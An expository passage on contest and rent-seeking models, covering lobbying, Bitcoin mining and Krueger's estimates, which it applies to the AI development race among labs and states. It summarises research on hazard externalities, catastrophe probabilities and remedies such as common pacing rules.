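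Tullock's other explanation was that politicians must hide their favours in roundabout forms, which may make the prize look larger than it is. An import quota might cost consumers $100 million but bring the protected firms only $30 million, because they produce at higher cost than the foreign firms they replace. If the firms spend $15 million to get the quota, they have spent half of their prize, but an observer who compares the lobbying with the consumers' loss will calculate 15 percent.

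Money may also have little influence on the decision. If r is 0.1, two equal contestants together spend only 5 percent of the prize. Official lobbying figures also leave out what firms spend on campaign contributions, advertising and research that supports their case. Any of these explanations could be right for a particular favour, and we cannot tell which from total spending.

### Bitcoin mining: close to full dissipation

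Bitcoin mining fits the lottery contest unusually well. About every ten minutes, computers around the world compete to add the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger. The first owner, or miner, whose computers find a number that solves a puzzle wins, and the only way to find it is by guessing. A miner who makes 2 percent of the guesses therefore wins about 2 percent of the time, and the losers get nothing back for their electricity. Since April 2024, the winner has received 3.125 new bitcoins plus transaction fees. All miners together receive about 450 new bitcoins a day.

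Anyone who can buy the machines can mine bitcoin. When miners add computing power, the system makes the puzzle harder, so the winners still share about 450 bitcoins a day, and one miner can win more only if others win less. With thousands of miners, the formula for equal players gives total spending very close to the full reward.

Real miners have different costs, and those with cheap electricity keep some of the prize. Suppose half of the computing power costs 4 cents per unit to run, the other half costs 8 cents, and the more expensive half just breaks even. Together, the miners then spend 75 percent of the reward, and those with cheap electricity keep the other 25 percent as profit. To calculate the real percentage, we would need to know what miners pay for electricity and machines, which many of them keep private.

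The percentage also moves with the price of bitcoin, because miners must buy machines before they know what the rewards will be worth. If the price falls, they keep running any machine that still earns more than its electricity costs, even if it will never repay its purchase price. Total costs can then exceed the reward for a time. After the price rises sharply, miners make large profits until new machines arrive.

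Even if mining uses up the entire reward, some of the spending is useful because the computing power protects the ledger. Anyone who wanted to rewrite recent payments would have to outpace the honest miners. But competition for the reward won't necessarily provide the right amount of protection.

The difference in entry helps explain why the two cases give opposite results. New miners can join whenever mining is profitable, while a lobbyist may need years to build the necessary connections. The official who hands out the favour also need not reward the biggest spender.

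### Krueger's estimates for India and Turkey

In her 1974 article, Krueger estimated that rents were worth 7.3 percent of national income in India in 1964, most of them from import licences, and that rents from import licences in Turkey in 1968 were worth about 15 percent of national output. Later writers often quote these figures as the cost of rent-seeking, but they are estimates of the rents themselves, not of what people spent to win them.

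Krueger estimated the value of the prizes and did not measure what people spent to win them. Like Posner, she assumed that people keep entering until the competition has used up the whole rent, so she counted the full value of the rents as the loss. If Indian firms had spent only half that value competing for the rents, the loss would have been about 3.7 percent of national income, and her data would have been the same.

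A direct test would have to measure the effort people put into winning the prize. Krueger described one form of this effort. When officials gave out licences in proportion to the size of firms' factories, firms had reason to build capacity they did not need. An investigator could add up the cost of that capacity and of the time people spent pursuing licences, then compare the total with the value of the licences.

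### How far to adjust a prediction

The formulas predict whether spending will rise or fall more reliably than they predict how much people will spend. In his 2018 review, Sheremeta found that most of the predicted directions hold in laboratory experiments. Total spending rises with the size of the prize and the number of contestants, and falls when contestants are unequal or luck matters more.

An estimate of total spending should start with the equilibrium prediction and go higher only if the real contest resembles the experiments, meaning that the prize is clear, spending improves the odds of winning, and the contestants have not agreed to hold back. The last condition matters because two contestants who can talk to each other often agree to spend almost nothing. If these conditions hold, Fallucchi and colleagues' results suggest adding about 13 percent for experienced contestants who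 can see one another's past spending, and about 67 percent for those who cannot. For two equal firms competing for $100, this would raise the prediction from $50 to between $56 and $84.

With larger groups, the adjusted figure may exceed the value of the prize. Contestants can spend that much in a single contest, but firms cannot keep losing money indefinitely. A forecast of average spending over many years should therefore not exceed the prize's value, unless the contestants want something besides money or have backers who will cover their losses. If the contest does not resemble the experiments, as with much lobbying, records of actual spending are a better guide than any percentage from a laboratory.

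Even the 13 and 67 percent are rough guesses when the contestants are large organisations. A student who wastes a few dollars of the experimenter's money has little reason to work out a better bid, and players spend less when they had to earn the money first. A company about to commit billions can hire analysts, study its rivals and change course over several years, which should reduce simple mistakes. But its managers are also spending other people's money, and they may gain more from winning than they lose from failing. We cannot learn from experiments with students which influence is stronger.

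## Applying the model to AI development by labs and states

On the bleakest view, the AI race is an all-pay auction. Companies buy chips and train models before anyone knows who will lead, and the losers cannot get their money back. If AI systems soon do most AI research, a small lead could grow until one company has almost the whole market, so the highest bidder would be certain to win. Even two or three equal bidders would then spend, on average, the full value of the prize in total. Companies may spend more than the expected profits if they also want the glory of being first or fear what a rival would do with the technology.

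Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The plans listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026. We cannot calculate a dissipation rate from these figures, because nobody knows what winning is worth and the companies also use the new data centres to serve paying customers.

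### A trillion-dollar prize

Suppose three equal labs compete for a prize of $1 trillion. In a lottery contest, they spend two-thirds of it, or $667 billion. Each lab spends $222 billion for a one-in-three chance of winning, so it expects to gain $111 billion. In an all-pay auction, they spend $1 trillion on average and expect to gain nothing. Their total spending exceeds the prize in about 48 percent of plays.

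Real labs are unequal. Suppose winning is worth $1 trillion to one lab, $600 billion to another and $500 billion to a third, perhaps because they have different numbers of customers. In an all-pay auction, the weakest lab stays out and the other two together spend an average of $480 billion. *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2019) also found that only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-takes-all race. In a lottery contest, all three labs compete but together spend less, $429 billion.

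Part of the money goes to chip makers as profit, which is a transfer rather than waste. *The Power Game*, an unpublished draft, models a similar effect, in which scarce computing power turns the race into profits for whoever owns the inputs. Other spending pays for data centres that customers use. Suppose that $150 billion of the $667 billion spent in the lottery contest is suppliers' profit, and that customers get services worth $300 billion. The waste is then $217 billion, about 22 percent of the prize.

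A more careful estimate comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) fits a contest model to company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline, companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, so about two-thirds of the money would be worth spending even without a race. If customers buy little more computing when its price falls, companies invest about three times the best amount.

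Little of the excess will be useful later. After the telecoms crash of 2001, new companies could buy long-lived networks cheaply. AI chips, however, have short useful lives, as Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) point out in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, so a failed competitor's chips may be nearly obsolete by the time anyone else can buy them.

BIS economists found that total costs could exceed total payoffs in adverse scenarios, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*. This is compatible with the proof that expected spending never exceeds the prize, because companies commit their money before they learn what the prize is worth. Some are also borrowing to invest, so lenders would bear part of any loss.

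### How long a lead lasts

The prize for being first may be much smaller than a trillion dollars, because rivals can catch up quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) uses this case to argue that a leader often helps its rivals catch up. Competitors also train their models on the leader's outputs. Anthropic found that campaigns to do this had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

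Suppose the $1 trillion prize is $100 billion a year for ten years, but rivals catch up after four months. Being first is then worth about $33 billion, and three equal labs in a lottery contest would spend a total of $22 billion on it. If they invested hundreds of billions, either they would have to earn the money back by serving customers, or they would have to be overestimating how long a lead lasts.

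Cheap rivals also limit what a leader can charge. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Claude cost $25. Such competition leaves most of the value with users, so the labs may spend a large share of their own prize even though society would benefit from more investment.

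Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because rivals cannot easily copy their factories and practical skills. AI that improves itself might also produce a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the improvement. Even a short lead could matter a great deal, because if AI made research ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of research at the old pace.

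### A race that uses up safety

Labs can also compete by taking risks. A lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled how much this pressure speeds labs up.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable for the whole period. Another 5 percent goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before each advance, but is exposed for longer to the dangers of its existing models. With Gan's numbers, the extra learning usually outweighs the longer exposure.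 A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

If the three labs avoid catastrophe, one wins a prize worth half of the industry's total value, and all three divide the other half equally. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. Gan calls the strength of this effect κ (kappa) and sets it at 0.075 per month. At that value, a lab that finishes a year before two rivals who tie with each other wins 55 percent of the time, so the contest is far from winner-takes-all. The r in Gan's formulas is a discount rate, not Tullock's decisiveness, and it reduces a payoff's value by 0.25 percent for each month a lab waits.

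Suppose a lab could finish one month sooner while its two rivals keep their pace. Being paid earlier raises its expected payoff by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning also rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which adds another 2.5 percent. The lab weighs this 2.75 percent gain against the extra danger to itself but ignores the danger to its rivals, which bear two-thirds of the loss. The part of the added danger that falls on others is the hazard externality.

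Each lab therefore speeds up until finishing another month sooner would cause the three labs a combined loss of about 8.3 percent (three times 2.75 percent). A common rule that sets one pace for all labs is based on the whole danger, and no lab gains on another when all speed up together. Under such a rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by more than 0.25 percent, a threshold 33 times lower than without the rule.

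| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If Gan instead removes the hazard externality first, the probability falls to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same chance of winning.

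By Chung's measure, the racing labs lose about 70 percent of the value they could expect under the common rule, after allowing for both catastrophe and delay. The loss is this large even though the model does not include wasted money.

These results describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and set κ to produce that share, so the model provides no independent evidence that the commercial contest is this strong. If racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap when done first and 20 percent when done second.

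The case for delay also depends on safety research progressing steadily while labs wait. If labs learned nothing by waiting, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow them.

### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of labs, from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, but they divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, whereas Gan gives each new lab its own computing power. In their model, the industry moves resources from safety to speed as the number of firms grows.

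They also found that when enough firms compete, each keeps racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, even though it expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

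For example, suppose ten firms compete for $100 billion, and their race has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost each of them $200 billion. Before counting effort, each firm expects to lose $50 billion, because its chance of winning is worth $10 billion and its expected loss from the catastrophe is $60 billion. If one firm quits, the other nine carry on, and the firm that quit expects to lose nearly $60 billion.

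Firms can therefore expect to lose even in equilibrium, because spending nothing does not protect them from a danger that the race itself creates.

Competition can also make firms too slow to deploy AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, although a first-mover advantage can lead them to deploy too early.

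### When rivals can stop

Whether firms stop may depend on how quickly each can see what the other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Each advance by the leader raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. At some point the risk is high enough that a firm would stop if its rival did.

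If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither advances further than it would alone. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster happens, because a firm that stops gives up profits while its rival continues. With faster but still imperfect monitoring, both eventually stop, but each would prefer that the other stop first.

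Fudenberg and Koh also model trust by supposing that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. In one version of the model, when trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, and better monitoring can at first make an immediate stop harder to sustain, because it lets each firm wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

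In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the two economists also studied firms that can pause and restart while safety research catches up. They found that faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour slowing down, but that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology can.

### Races between states

States may value a lead for military reasons as well as for profit. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, both are harmed.

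Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 40. Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to win, while a country that accelerates against a careful rival wins 70 percent of the time. Accelerating brings an expected gain of 12, which is 20 percent of the difference in value between first and second. If the shared cost is 5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both end up with 65 instead of the 70 they would have had by being careful.

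If the shared damage is 20, a country does best to be careful as long as its rival is careful too. But if the rival accelerates, the country will also accelerate, because the damage will happen anyway. The countries therefore need a way to verify each other's restraint, since a mistaken belief that the other is racing is enough to start a race.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a state might choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest, even if its rival races. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while one that wins after pausing has none. Under their formulas, if the states are evenly matched, the prize is winner-takes-all and there is little technological uncertainty, a mutual pause becomes stable once the harm from losing control reaches 1.6 times the value of a safe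 victory. Above 8.9 times that value, each state pauses regardless of what its rival does.

The two models differ on whether one state can reduce the danger alone. In RAND's model, one country that accelerates is enough to impose the whole shared cost. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, and a state that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of beating an equal rival that races. That chance is hard to reconcile with a real moratorium, because a state that has stopped development cannot finish first. If it had no chance of winning, its pause would not reduce the danger, and it would always do better to race if its rival did. This objection defeats the argument for pausing alone but not the argument for a mutual pause.

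Both models favour restraint when winning brings less of an advantage. If the loser still gets 30 percent as much as the winner, Roussel and colleagues' thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, the advantage is smaller than supporters of racing assume. If AI knowledge leaks as quickly as Arbel and Tokson believe, a government that treats the race as winner-takes-all is taking extra risks for a temporary lead.

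### What each remedy changes

Gan's model allows a rough comparison of remedies, all starting from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

| Remedy | What changes | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller prize | The prize falls from half to a quarter of the industry's value | 49% |
| Fewer racers | Two labs instead of three | 53% |
| Published findings | Every lab shares its capability research at once | 6% |
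| Common rule | One pace for all labs | 6% |
| Common rule with a deadline | One pace, with at most 12 months of delay | 47% |
| More safety research | Every lab gives safety 25% of its computing power | 54% |
| One lab's restraint | One lab adopts the pace of the common rule | 57% |

Companies can shrink the prize they compete for by agreeing to share part of it. If the three labs in the trillion-dollar lottery split half of the prize equally regardless of who won, they would compete only for the other half, and their total spending would fall from $667 billion to $333 billion. Companies could also adopt a Windfall Clause, a pledge to give away part of any extreme profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that companies would often still want to join after learning who is ahead, which makes an earlier pledge more credible. But companies cannot share the prestige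 of being first, and states may be unwilling to share military power.

Reducing the number of racers weakens both the contest and the hazard externality, but it may leave customers facing a monopoly. Limiting each firm's resources is less reliable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, extra computing power can leave more room for safety. They also suggest a cautious public project, which could encourage private firms to slow down.

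Publishing every finding immediately would remove both forces in Gan's model. No lab could get ahead, and because each lab's research would advance all the others, each would take into account the full danger to itself. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they published. Gan also considers only the danger of AI escaping human control, so the 6 percent figure excludes what criminals might do with published research.

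A common rule works only if labs cannot secretly break it, since each would gain by speeding up while the others obeyed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and outside audits but does not limit their speed. That omission matters because Gan finds that when every lab devotes a quarter of its computing power to safety, the labs respond by racing harder. The risk then falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety effort under a common rule.

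When one lab slows down alone, its rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. Risk falls by only 27 percent as much as it would under a common rule. If the prize were smaller relative to what each lab keeps anyway, rivals might respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. Restraint works better in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm has only one rival and that rival would rather stop too once the danger is high enough. One firm's visible decision to stop can therefore end the race.
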